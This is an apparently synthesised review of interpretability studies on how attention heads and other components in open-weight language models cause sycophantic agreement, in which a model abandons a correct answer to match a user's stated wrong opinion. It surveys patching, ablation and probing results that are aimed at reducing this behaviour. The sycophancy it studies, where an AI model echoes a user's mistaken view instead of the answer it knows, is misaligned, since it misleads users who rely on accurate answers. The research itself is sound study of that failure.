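# Attention heads and other model components that drive sycophantic agreement

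## What sycophantic agreement is and how its causes inside a model are tested

Sycophantic agreement is a failure in which a large language model gives a wrong answer to match the user's view, even though it answers correctly when the user states no view. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a four-option science question. The model correctly picks (D), helium, when given only the question, but picks (B), hydrogen, when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)".

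Both runs use the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, so the model still has whatever let it answer correctly. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) examines a closely related case, in which a persuasive passage changes the answer, and concludes that the error arises while the model processes the extra text rather than from a false fact stored in the weights. Some part of the network must behave differently as the model processes the user's sentence and produces its next word, and researchers with access to the internals can look for that part. They work on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Most of the models studied have about 7 to 9 billion parameters, though *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) covers models from 1.5 to 72 billion.

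Several groups report that a small set of components drives the switch to sycophantic agreement, and some have edited those components to make a model less sycophantic. They disagree about what information the components carry, how many there are, and whether editing them affects the model's knowledge and helpfulness.

### Stated opinions, pushback and flattery

A stated opinion names or describes the answer the user prefers, as in "I believe the answer is (B)". In another version of the experiment, Chen, Ying and colleagues had the user describe hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars", without giving the word or the letter. Content-free pushback comes after the model has answered and proposes no alternative. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, used the wording "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The difference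 matters when searching inside the model because a stated opinion indicates an answer that some component could pass along, whereas after pushback the model has to produce the wrong answer itself.

Chen, Ying and colleagues follow earlier work in distinguishing sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise, which means excessive compliments. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model can call a user's essay brilliant without changing any factual answer.

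The measured rate of agreement depends on which questions are counted. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put a randomly chosen wrong opinion in front of questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. Seven models of similar size picked the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. That figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway. Chen, Ying and colleagues isolate the answers a model gave up by counting only questions that it answers correctly both before and after the options swap positions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, flipped on 32.8% of these questions when the user stated an opinion, even though a flip on any one of the three wrong options was enough for a question to count.

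### The parts of a transformer

All the models in this research are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, at each token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds its output to it. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron, the feed-forward part). Leaving aside some normalisation steps, the update at each position is

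vector after the layer = vector before the layer + sum of the heads' outputs + the MLP's output

Because the outputs are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one without changing the others in the same layer. Patching and ablation both rely on this.

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions into the current one through two separable operations. One pair of matrices, the QK (query and key) circuit, determines how much weight the head gives to each position. Another pair, the OV (output and value) circuit, determines what the head writes from those positions. A user's opinion could therefore affect a head by drawing its attention to a different position or by changing the content at a position it already attends to. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. A head works in a narrow slice of the vector, often 64 dimensions out of hundreds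 or thousands, and two heads can write to slices that do not overlap. This is one reason to hope that editing a few heads might leave the rest of the model undisturbed.

An MLP transforms each position's vector separately and moves nothing between positions.

The model computes its next token from the residual stream at the last prompt token. It multiplies the final vector there by the unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Chen, Ying and colleagues end their prompts with the half-finished reply "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the answer letter. The user's "(B)" is at an earlier position, and only attention heads can carry its influence to the last one, because MLPs process each position separately. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) draws the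 same contrast to explain why an intervention on certain heads makes a model less likely to reverse itself under pushback. MLPs can still contribute to sycophancy by changing the vector that a head reads or by processing what the head has delivered.

### Reading a model without changing it

The logit lens applies the output matrix early. A researcher takes the residual stream at the last prompt token after some middle layer and treats it as though the model had stopped there:

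probabilities = softmax(W · Norm(h))

Here h is the vector at that layer, Norm is the model's final normalisation step and W is the output matrix. Repeating the calculation at every layer gives a curve for each answer letter. If the researcher compares only the four letters, every curve starts near 0.25, which is chance, and at some layer the curve for the eventual answer rises above the others.

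The lens shows the layer at which an answer becomes readable, but not what put it there. Wang and colleagues note that the early layers often yield generic, unfocused predictions. Chen, Ying and colleagues point out that the vector might already hold a reference to the option the user prefers, but in a form that the output matrix does not translate into a letter, so the lens would miss it.

A linear probe, a small classifier trained on recorded activations, can detect such a reference, for example by predicting from one head's output which letter the user named. Chen, Ying and colleagues compress each head's output to ten dimensions, fit a four-way logistic regression and test it on held-out questions. They then repeat the procedure with shuffled labels to get a fairer baseline than 25%, since the four answers are not equally common and a classifier could beat 25% by favouring the most frequent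 letter.

High probe accuracy means that the information is present in the head's output, but later components may not use it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* compares the 32 heads of the model Gemma-3 with the highest probe accuracy for sycophancy against the 32 with the lowest. This ranking identifies heads where a probe can detect sycophancy. Testing whether those heads contribute to the behaviour requires intervening on them, which the paper does by steering, or pushing a component's output in a chosen direction.

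### Changing one part at a time

Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's output with the saved value. If the model's output moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

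For sycophantic agreement, the pair of prompts is the plain question and the same question with the opinion added. The researcher runs the plain question and saves every head's output at the last prompt token. The researcher then runs the prompt with the opinion 1,024 times, each time replacing a different head's output with its saved value, and measures how much this restores the correct answer.

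The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Both runs contain the same question and options, so the patch changes only the part of a head's output that varies with the opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues value patching for this selectivity but add that the result does not show what else a head does. To distinguish the effect of the opinion from an ordinary change of answer, they also use a third run that swaps the option letters and contains no opinion.

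The direction of the swap also matters. Copying plain-run activations into the opinion run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying opinion-run activations into the plain run tests whether the component's normal output is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. Suppose two heads both carry the user's opinion and either one is enough to flip the answer. Restoring one head leaves the answer wrong because the other still carries the opinion, but inserting either head's opinion-run output into the plain run makes the answer wrong. If the flip requires both heads, the results reverse, so a search in only one direction can miss components that matter.

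The choice of layer can also mislead. If a researcher replaces the entire residual stream at the last prompt token in a late layer with its value from the plain run, the right answer will usually return, because that value already contains what the earlier layers computed. The researcher can conclude only that the cause lies at or before that layer.

Path patching confines the effect of an altered output to a chosen route through the model, whereas ordinary patching lets it affect everything downstream. In the procedure from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the researcher changes one head's output, holds all other heads at their original outputs, lets the MLPs recompute, and records what reaches the receiver. The receiver can be the input of a later head or the final vector from which the model computes its logits. This lets the researcher distinguish a head that affects the answer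 directly from one that acts through another head.

Chen, Huang and colleagues used path patching to rank attention heads by their effect on how the model responds to pushback. One prompt contained "I don't think that is true, are you sure?" and its counterpart contained "I do think that is true, are you sure?" Their score compares the logits of "Apologies", which begins a reply that gives in, and "Yes", which begins one that stands firm. It measures the model's readiness to admit a mistake, which is close to changing its answer but not the same. Before any intervention, Llama-2-13B Chat wrongly admitted mistakes on 99.92% of questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 81.11%.

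Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with an average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero is not a special value for the network, but they warn that both kinds tend to push the model further from its usual operating conditions than patching does. Chen, Ying and colleagues use zero ablation, while Chen, Huang and colleagues use mean ablation.

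Ablating a head removes its part in sycophancy along with everything else it does. That makes ablation imprecise for explaining a mechanism, but useful for testing whether some heads can be switched off without harming the model too much. Chen, Ying and colleagues therefore rank heads in two ways. For patching, they rank heads by how much of the right answer each restores. For ablation, they rank them by the sum of the model's accuracy on plain prompts and on opinion prompts when only that head is removed. The best heads to remove are not necessarily the ones that carry most of the opinion. A weak ablation effect also doesn't prove that a head is unimportant, because other heads sometimes partly compensate for its loss.

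### Putting a number on the effect

Patching experiments need a measure of how far the answer has returned. Chen, Ying and colleagues use the normalized logit difference. For each run, take the logit of the plain-run answer minus the logit of the changed answer, which in the opening example means the logit of (D) minus the logit of (B). The score is then

(patched − target) / (plain − target)

where "target" stands for the run that receives the patch, in this case the opinion run. Take some invented numbers. In the plain run the difference is 4, so (D) leads comfortably. In the opinion run it is −2, so (B) leads. After a patch to one head it is 1. The score is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5. A score of 0 means that the patch recovered nothing and a score of 1 that it recovered the whole gap. Negative scores are possible too, when a patch pushes the model further towards the wrong answer.

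The measured recovery from the same invented patch depends on the scale. A difference of 1 puts (D) ahead of (B), so counting correct answers would give complete recovery. Considering only those two letters, the probability of (D) is about 12% in the opinion run, 73% after the patch, and 98% in the plain run, which is a recovery of 71%.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because components add to the residual stream, and so roughly to the logits, in absolute amounts. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also recommend the logit difference, partly because a probability score may fail to detect components that work against the correct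 answer. Probability scores also inflate effects when the probability is near 50% and shrink them elsewhere, which can make a handful of heads seem more important than they are. Sun and colleagues report that one or a few heads account for most of the effect of persuasive text, but they measure that effect by the probability of the correct option. Their finding may well hold for logits too, though their measure could exaggerate how much those few heads stand out.

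The logit difference can also mislead. If a patch merely scrambles the model, so that (D) and (B) become equally likely, the difference rises from −2 to 0 and the score is 2/6, or 0.33, although the patch restored no knowledge. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits of the individual answers.

### What "compact and editable" would require

Calling the mechanism compact and editable means that it has few components, that changing them removes a large part of the sycophantic agreement, that the change has only a small effect on everything else the model does, and that the change works better than the same change to randomly chosen components.

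There is no fixed threshold for how many components count as few. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest weighing the size of a set of components against how much of the model's performance it recovers. For example, recovering 80% with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. Researchers who measure the effect on sycophancy often keep only the questions on which the user's opinion changes the model's answer. The sycophancy rate therefore starts at 100% by construction, and any drop describes the model's behavior on those questions only.

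The minimum check for side effects is accuracy on the same questions when no user opinion is present. This check is weak, since a model that ignored everything users said beyond the question could still pass it. Chen, Huang and colleagues also test reasoning, arithmetic and code generation after their edits. The comparison with random components guards against the scrambling problem, because damage to almost any part of a network might weaken its preference for the user's answer. Pandey uses a stricter comparison, choosing random heads whose output matrices have the same overall magnitude as those of the heads under test, so the strength of a head's output alone cannot explain the result.

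Researchers have proposed five accounts of the mechanism, using different prompts and tests, and some of them could be true together. Chen, Ying and colleagues propose that a few early heads move the user's stated opinion to the last prompt token before the model retrieves any answer. Sun and colleagues place the decisive change in the later heads that select the answer, which the user's claim redirects to the wrong option, and Wang and colleagues also see the model's preference shift in the later layers. Pandey argues that the important heads register the user's statement as false and that the model agrees anyway. A fourth account places the mechanism in MLP neurons or a single weight matrix, although Sun and colleagues found that MLP layers contributed far less than a few heads. The fifth account is that there is no single mechanism, since Chen, Ying and colleagues found that content-free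 pushback engages a substantially different set of heads from the one that carries a stated opinion.

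## A few early attention heads carry the user's opinion

Chen, Ying and colleagues make the most detailed case for a compact mechanism. They use the term "opinion heads" for the early heads that move the user's stated opinion to the last prompt token, and argue that this opinion then biases how the model retrieves the answer. They ran experiments on the instruction-tuned models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it.

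### Three runs of one question

Comparing a plain run with an opinion run is not enough to isolate the opinion. In the helium example, the plain run ends in (D) and the opinion run, which Chen, Ying and colleagues call the deceptive run, ends in (B). The prompts differ by one sentence from the user, but the answers differ too, and so does everything in the model that helps produce the letter. If restoring one head's plain-run output brings back (D), that head may carry the user's claim, or it may just pass on the answer the model has reached.

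The researchers therefore added a third run that contains no opinion but swaps the letters of the correct option and a wrong one. The text stays in place, so "(D) helium" becomes "(B) helium" and "(B) hydrogen" becomes "(D) hydrogen". A model that answers correctly now replies (B). Both altered runs end in (B), one because the user suggested it and the other because it now labels helium. If a head carries the answer, replacing its output with its output from the plain run should restore (D) in both altered runs. If it carries only the user's opinion, the replacement should restore (D) only in the opinion run, since the label-swapped prompt contains no opinion to remove.

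This works only on questions that the model answers by using the options. Chen, Ying and colleagues started with 2,476 questions from 15 MMLU subjects in the natural sciences, medicine and engineering, excluding subjects that depend on multi-step calculation and prompts longer than 1,000 characters. They then applied four screens, comparing the logits of the four answer letters at the last prompt token. First, the model had to choose the right letter on the plain prompt. Second and third, it had to choose the correct text's new letter when two labels were swapped, and again when the labels stayed in place and the texts were swapped, for each of the three wrong options. A model that kept answering (D) after helium had become (B) would be repeating a memorised letter or favouring a position, so its label-swapped run would be useless for studying retrieval. Fourth, at least one wrong option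 had to get a higher logit than the correct answer when the user stated it as an opinion. If several did, the researchers used the one that shifted the logits most.

The first three screens make it credible that the model can answer the questions correctly. The fourth limits the patching results to questions on which the model switches to the user's wrong answer, and the user always names the wrong answer most likely to cause that switch. In Llama, the fourth screen removed about two thirds of the questions that had passed the first three, because no wrong opinion changed the model's answer.

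### The opinion arrives before the answer

Earlier work placed the change late in the network. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how strongly each layer of Llama-3.1-8B favoured the correct option and the user's option. Neither option had a clear lead through the first ten layers. The runs with and without the user's opinion diverged at around layers 16 to 19, and the user's option dominated from about layer 19. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, attributed wrong hints on medical questions to people of varying expertise and also found a critical late layer in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They describe that layer as erasing the correct answer. However, the logit lens can miss an opinion that reaches the last token at an earlier layer.

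To look for such an earlier arrival, Chen, Ying and colleagues patched the whole residual stream at the last prompt token from the plain run into each altered run, one layer at a time, across Llama's layers 0 to 31. Patching into the label-swapped run had almost no effect up to layer 16, then recovered about two thirds of the logit gap over the next two layers. Patching into the opinion run began to have an effect around layer 12.

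In the label-swapped run, a vector transplanted at layer 14 does not yet contain an answer, so later heads still look up helium among the relabelled options and return (B), as they would without the patch. In the opinion run, the same transplant removes whatever trace of the opinion had reached the last token, and the answer moves back towards (D). Later heads could copy the opinion again, because the user's sentence is still in the prompt. Any shift towards (D) therefore means that at least part of the copying has finished by layer 14 and that later layers do not fully repeat it.

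The boundary between the two stages depends little on how it is defined. The researchers place it at the last layer where the median recovery in the label-swapped run stays below 0.1, which is layer 16 in Llama, 17 in Mistral and 27 in Gemma. Any cut-off between 0.050 and 0.131 gives the same three layers, as does taking the last layer at which no individual question recovers by half. Logit lens results support the same boundary. At that layer, the probability of the correct letter on the plain prompt is 0.23, 0.31 and 0.21 respectively, close to the chance level of 0.25, and one layer later it exceeds 0.4 in all three models.

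These results fit those of Wang and colleagues, who observed that the model never develops a strong preference for the correct answer when the user states an opinion. If the opinion is already at the last token when retrieval starts, the late shift is when the model turns it into a letter. Erasure is harder to reconcile with this order, because the last token would hold no correct answer to erase when the opinion arrives. Hints from named authorities may work differently from a bare "I believe the answer is (B)", or the correct answer may be present at other positions.

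### Early heads and late heads

The next step was to patch heads one at a time. The boundary divides Llama's heads into 544 in layers 0 to 16 and 480 in layers 17 to 31. Each head received two scores, measuring how far patching it restored the plain-run answer in the opinion run and in the label-swapped run.

The two scores correlate at 0.85 among the late heads but only 0.26 among the early heads. The late heads that bring back (D) after a user has argued for (B) are largely the same ones that bring it back after a change of labels, so they seem to deliver answers in general, with no special role in sycophancy. Chen, Ying and colleagues call them answer retrieval heads.

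That low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Replacing the entire last-token vector before layer 17 barely affects the label-swapped run, so a single early head is unlikely to score much there, and scores near zero will correlate weakly with almost anything. The better evidence is that a few early heads have a sizeable effect in the opinion run, while early heads as a whole have almost none in the label-swapped run.

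The researchers used linear probes to examine what each group of heads writes to the last token. For every head, they trained one probe to predict the correct answer and another to predict the user's answer, separately for the plain run and the opinion run. The plain run is a control because it contains no stated opinion. They compressed the outputs from both runs together to make the accuracies comparable. In the opinion run, probes on the opinion heads could decode which answer the user preferred at a depth where the logit lens does not yet show an answer. The answer retrieval heads carry the answer the model is about to give, which is the user's answer when a wrong opinion has swayed the model.

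### Patching and ablating the opinion heads

If the opinion heads carry what the probes detect, replacing their outputs with those from the plain run should undo the sycophancy. Chen, Ying and colleagues ranked the heads by individual effect and patched them cumulatively. In Llama, patching four of the 1,024 heads cut the sycophancy rate from 100% to 13.5%, and patching more changed little.

| Model | Answer retrieval begins | Sycophancy after patching opinion heads | Largest gain in accuracy under a wrong opinion from ablating one head | Largest loss of plain accuracy from ablating one head |
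|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Layer 17 of 0–31 | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Layer 18 of 0–31 | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Layer 28 of 0–41 | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

The signal is more spread out in Mistral and Gemma than in Llama, the model used for most of the detailed results. But it is still reasonably compact in both. Intervening on ten heads, about 1% of Mistral's total and 1.5% of Gemma's 672, removes more than three quarters of the sycophancy on these questions.

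Patching would make a poor remedy because it needs the activations from a prompt without the opinion, and anyone who could remove the opinion could just have the model answer that prompt instead. Ablation is more practical because it needs no second run. But ablating a head also removes anything else the head does, so the researchers ranked heads for this test by the model's accuracy after ablation on prompts with and without the opinion, rather than by their patching scores.

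The screens kept only questions that the model answered correctly when asked plainly and incorrectly when the user stated a wrong opinion. Removing one head in Llama let the model keep its correct answer on 44% of these questions despite the wrong opinion. The largest drop in plain accuracy from removing a single head was 6 points, possibly from a different head. No single head in Mistral or Gemma produced half of Llama's gain. Removing several heads together reduced sycophancy substantially, and Chen, Ying and colleagues describe factual accuracy as largely intact, though plain accuracy is a weak check on side effects.

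Starting from 100% makes these results look somewhat stronger than they are, because a question on which the user's option barely overtook the correct one might flip back after almost any disturbance. In their study of persuasive passages, Sun and colleagues excluded such near ties by requiring the chosen answer to lead by at least 0.10 in probability in both runs. The fourth screen in the sycophancy experiments requires only a higher logit. However, those experiments used the most effective wrong opinion for each question, which should widen the margins. In Llama, patching the heads ranked below the top four also added little, whereas arbitrary disturbance should have kept flipping the fragile cases.

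A larger gap is that the fourth screen removed the questions where the model resists the user's opinion. Patching only the cases where the model gives in cannot show whether the same heads also carry the opinion to the last token when the model resists. If they do, the opinion heads are a necessary part of the failure, but some other component determines whether the model yields.

### Free-form answers, second turns and descriptions

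Chen, Ying and colleagues repeated the head-by-head patching in three other formats, because a head that mattered only when a user typed "(B)" would be a narrow finding, perhaps a quirk of multiple-choice prompts.

The first was TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers. It doesn't supply wrong options, so the researchers had each model generate several candidate answers and used its highest-ranked wrong one as the user's opinion. A second language model checked that this candidate was a sensible answer and not another name for the correct one. The researchers kept the questions on which the model switched to the user's answer, and measured the model's preference at the first token of the answer. In all three models, the early heads that had carried the user's opinion when it was a letter also carried these free-form opinions. The user in this test always proposes an answer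 the model already found fairly plausible, so the model may be easier to persuade, but this does not obviously affect which heads carry the opinion.

In the multi-round format, the model first gives the correct answer, and the user then replies "I don't think that's right. I believe the answer is (B)." The researchers copied each head's output from just before the model's first answer to just before its second. In Llama, the early heads' scores correlated at 0.73 with those from the original single-turn prompts, and eight of the top ten heads were the same.

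The description format is the most demanding test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a noun phrase for every wrong option, with a median length of ten words. A filter checked each phrase for the option's letter and any content word from the option's text, and the researchers discarded a question if a rewrite could not remove the shared wording. The correlation with the original scores was 0.86 in Llama, again with eight of the top ten heads in common. Descriptions also produced more sycophancy than letters did in all three models, so the heads were not responding to a weaker form of the original pressure. The overlap in heads does not extend to content-free pushback.

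The opinion heads are unlikely to be ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. An induction head might look like an opinion head because the prompt contains "the answer is (B)" and the reply begins "the answer is (". The test for this used a string of 50 random tokens, repeated once. An induction head should attend to the token that came next in the first copy and raise that token's logit. Seven of Llama's heads scored in the top 5% on both measures, but none of them was among its ten opinion heads. Five of the twenty opinion heads in Mistral and three of the twenty in Gemma attended this way, but none passed the logit test.

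The copying test multiplies a head's output directly by the output matrix, as the logit lens does, so it would miss a head that copied an answer in an intermediate form that this multiplication doesn't reveal. The descriptions are stronger evidence against simple copying because there is no matching token to copy.

### A pointer to the answer or the answer itself

The model has to get from "the lightest and most abundant element" to hydrogen, and from hydrogen to (B). It could do this at the tokens of the user's sentence, in which case the opinion heads would copy a finished answer to the last token. Alternatively, the opinion heads could deliver a pointer to the user's preferred answer, which the later heads could use to fetch the answer from the prompt. The probe results are compatible with either possibility.

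To test whether a head carries the user's answer itself or a pointer to its place in the prompt, Chen, Ying and colleagues moved the head's output between unrelated TriviaQA questions. Suppose one user claims Saturn is the largest planet and another claims Charlotte Brontë wrote *Emma*. The researchers would insert a head's output from the planet prompt at the last token of the *Emma* prompt and measure how much more likely the reply "Saturn" becomes. Its probability should rise if the head carries the answer itself, but change little if the head carries a pointer, because the *Emma* prompt doesn't contain "Saturn".

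Answer retrieval heads substantially raised the probability of the foreign answer. In Llama, opinion heads had about one fifth of that effect on log-probability, and the pattern was similar in the other two models. The researchers conclude that opinion heads mainly carry a reference.

That reading is plausible, but the test supports it only through a weak effect, which could have another cause. An answer retrieval head writes close to the output, so few later layers can alter its contribution. An opinion head writes earlier, and many later heads and MLPs, all working on the question about *Emma*, can override what it has written. An early head that carried "Saturn" itself might therefore lose much of its influence before the output. An effect of one fifth is also not zero, so opinion heads may carry some content alongside the reference.

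*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports a more decisive pointer test on a different task. The researchers gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks, and asked what one character believes a container holds. In one example, the correct answer to the original story is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, and its answer is tea. When the researchers copied the last token's vector from the second story into the first after layer 56, the model replied "tea", as expected if the vector carried the answer itself. When they copied it at layers 34 to 52, the model replied "beer", which is the other drink in the original story and the correct answer to neither version. At those layers, the vector must have specified a position in the story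 rather than the answer, and the model retrieved the drink at that position.

The label-swapped prompt would allow a similar test of opinion heads. Researchers could take an opinion head's output from the run where the user names hydrogen and insert it into the run where hydrogen is labelled (D). If the head points to the hydrogen option, the model should move towards (D). If the head carries the letter the user typed, the model should stay with (B). This test would predict a specific new answer, whereas the cross-question test predicts only a small change.

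Identifying the type of pointer would also help. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes three ways in which language models retrieve an item from earlier text: by the position of the group it belongs to, by another item in that group which the question mentions, and by a "reflexive" pointer that originates from the item and leads back to it. The small effect that Chen, Ying and colleagues observed could come from either a reflexive pointer to Saturn, which would match nothing in the *Emma* prompt, or a positional pointer to whatever the user proposed, which would match Charlotte Brontë and leave the reply unchanged.

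### How far the finding extends

The experiments covered only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and factual questions with a single stated opinion, limits the paper acknowledges. Whether the same heads carry a user's preferences through a long conversation is untested. Both groups of heads have counterparts in the version of Llama before instruction tuning, so the arrangement does not come purely from training a model to please its users.

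The order of the prompt may also matter more than the choice of models. Tokens in these transformers cannot attend to later tokens. In the prompts for the comparison with the untuned model, the wrong answer comes after the four options, so the vectors at the option tokens cannot contain any trace of it, and the last token is a natural place for heads to move it. Sun and colleagues put their persuasive passage before the options. In their experiments the early heads changed the vectors at the option tokens instead, and in Llama-3-8B the most influential head below layer 17 restored about a fifth as much probability as the strongest head in layer 17. The boundary between early and late heads falls in the same place in these two closely related models, but the route from the user's claim to the late heads appears to depend on the claim's position in the prompt.

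The name "opinion heads" may be too specific as well. Patching from a prompt with no claim identifies heads that respond to a proposed answer, whoever proposes it. In the comparison with the untuned model, the inserted sentence was "The answer is (B)", with no speaker, and early heads carried that too. However, Wang and colleagues found that "I believe" produces more sycophancy than "They believe", so the speaker has some influence on behaviour. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) disabled 1,000 weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they had selected using only examples of sycophancy. The model also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results. This finding is about weights, so it does not transfer directly to heads, but it makes it less likely that the early heads respond only to what users believe.

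*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution about compactness. It studies directions in the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that make the model's replies more or less sycophantic, and traces the connections between components upstream and downstream of them. The downstream structure was compact. Steering the model away from sycophancy through only 2,998 connections lowered its average sycophancy score on held-out questions from 80.2 to 39.4, compared with 38.7 when the steering was unrestricted and 79.7 when it went through a random set of connections. Upstream, where the model uses the prompt to set its position along a direction, the method needed 16,451 connections to reach the paper's 85% standard for one direction and did not reach it for the other with 14,656. It needed only 699 for the direction that governs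 refusal.

Their model was following an instruction to behave sycophantically or not, which is quite different from deferring to a mistaken user, so their finding that many upstream components are involved may not apply to stated opinions. Still, the result shows that a few components can be enough to control a behaviour even if they don't normally produce it. This objection applies less to Chen, Ying and colleagues, because their patches insert outputs that the model itself produced on the plain prompt rather than an artificial push. Those patches cover only the transfer to the last token. Many more components could still be involved in representing the opinion at the user's own words, before any opinion head copies it.

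## The user's claim redirects the late heads that select the answer

Opinion heads only bring the user's claim to the last prompt token, so a later component has to choose the answer letter. Sun and colleagues trace that choice to one or two attention heads per model, which copy whichever answer option they attend to. On their account, a misleading passage changes the answer by making those heads attend to the wrong option. Joswin and colleagues also find a late change, but conclude that it destroys the model's representation of the correct answer. The difference matters for any repair because a model can recover the correct answer only if it still represents it.

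### A late shift in preference

Wang and colleagues followed the change layer by layer in two of their seven models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used the logit lens to get a logit for each answer letter and rescaled the four logits into a "decision score":

score of an option = (its logit − lowest of the four) / (highest of the four − lowest of the four)

The leading option always scores 1 and the weakest 0, so the score shows which option leads but not by how much. The shift towards the user's option comes at about layer 19 in Llama and at layer 22 in Qwen.

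They also compared the full next-token distributions that the lens gives for the plain and opinion prompts. Their measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. The divergence rose later than the decision score, and Wang and colleagues interpret the delay as two stages, a change in preference followed by a deeper change in representation. The lens could also cause the delay, since its unfocused early predictions would look alike for the two prompts regardless of what the model had already computed.

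To test for causation, they swapped hidden states between the runs at the layer where they found the greatest divergence, which was layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen. Inserting the opinion run's state into the plain run raised Llama's sycophancy rate to 47%. With the reverse swap, the rate "dropped 36%", which could mean 36 percentage points or 36% of the starting rate. But layer 32 is Llama's last layer, so the swap replaces a nearly finished answer. Llama agrees with the user on 46% to 49% of questions when the user states an opinion and a level of expertise, so 47% is about what one would expect if the swap simply carried over the opinion run's answer.

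Models agree more often with a belief introduced by "I believe" than with the same belief attributed to someone else. The difference averages 16 percentage points across the seven models and three levels of expertise in the paper's tables, although the paper's text gives 13.6%.

### Heads that copy the option they attend to

The prompts used by Sun and colleagues resemble stated opinions. The user offers to "make the case for the answer I believe", gives an argument and then lists the options. In the plain version, the user has no preferred answer. The main dataset has 489 factual questions with nine appeals each, based on logic, credibility or emotion. When a model had answered a question correctly without an appeal, adding one led to a wrong answer in 34% of cases for Gemma-3-12B and 63% for OLMo-2-7B, with Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B in between, even though the system message included an instruction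 to put accuracy before agreement.

Sun and colleagues took the cases in which an appeal changed the answer and patched in one head at a time from the run without the appeal. A few heads had a larger effect than the rest. Sun and colleagues call these decision heads, and they have the same function as the answer retrieval heads that Chen, Ying and colleagues describe.

| Model | Answer retrieval head | Gain from replacing its whole output | Gain from the next-ranked head | Gain from replacing only its attention pattern |
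|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Layer 17, head 24 | 47.3 | 12.0 | 42.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Layer 29, head 11 | 65.7 | 12.5 | 56.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Layer 18, head 19 | 36.4 | 11.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 24, head 31 | 36.1 | 28.4 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 24, head 29 | 28.4 | 21.9 | 19.9 |

The gains are measured in percentage points of probability for the correct answer, which can exaggerate how much a few heads stand out. The paper's logit results show that this explains only part of the gap. In Llama, the top head has 3.9 times the effect of the next one on probability and 2.4 times on the correct answer's logit. The lead also shrinks but remains in Gemma and OLMo. In Qwen, the effect is less concentrated, since a third head affects the logit nearly as much as the second.

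Across prompts, the output of Llama's head varies mainly along three directions, which account for 85% of the variance. In these three dimensions, the outputs form four clusters, one for each option, arranged like the corners of a triangular pyramid. When an appeal succeeds, the output moves from the correct option's cluster to the cluster of the option the user argued for, and when it fails, the output stays in the correct option's cluster. Replacing only the part of the output that lies in these three dimensions raised the probability of the correct answer by 50 points, while replacing the rest of the output lowered it by 0.4 points.

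A head could produce such an output by working out the answer or by copying it. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors at the option tokens already form four clusters along the directions that the head's OV circuit reads. They passed the average vector for each option through that circuit and compared the result with the head's four corners. In Llama, the cosine similarity was above 0.99 for the same option and much lower for different options. Some heads in the other models showed a looser match, but the same option always matched best.

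If the head only copies, an appeal can change the answer by changing where the head attends. To test this, the researchers applied the head's attention weights from the plain run to the vectors from the persuaded run. The head then attended where it would have without the appeal, but the content still came from the prompt containing the appeal. This recovered nearly 90% of the gain from replacing the head's whole output in Llama, and about 70% to 87% in the other models.

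### What moves the attention

The score a head gives to a position depends on a query from the last token and a key from that position. Sun and colleagues approximated this calculation with one direction on each side:

score of option j ≈ (query feature of the last token) × constant × (key feature of option j)

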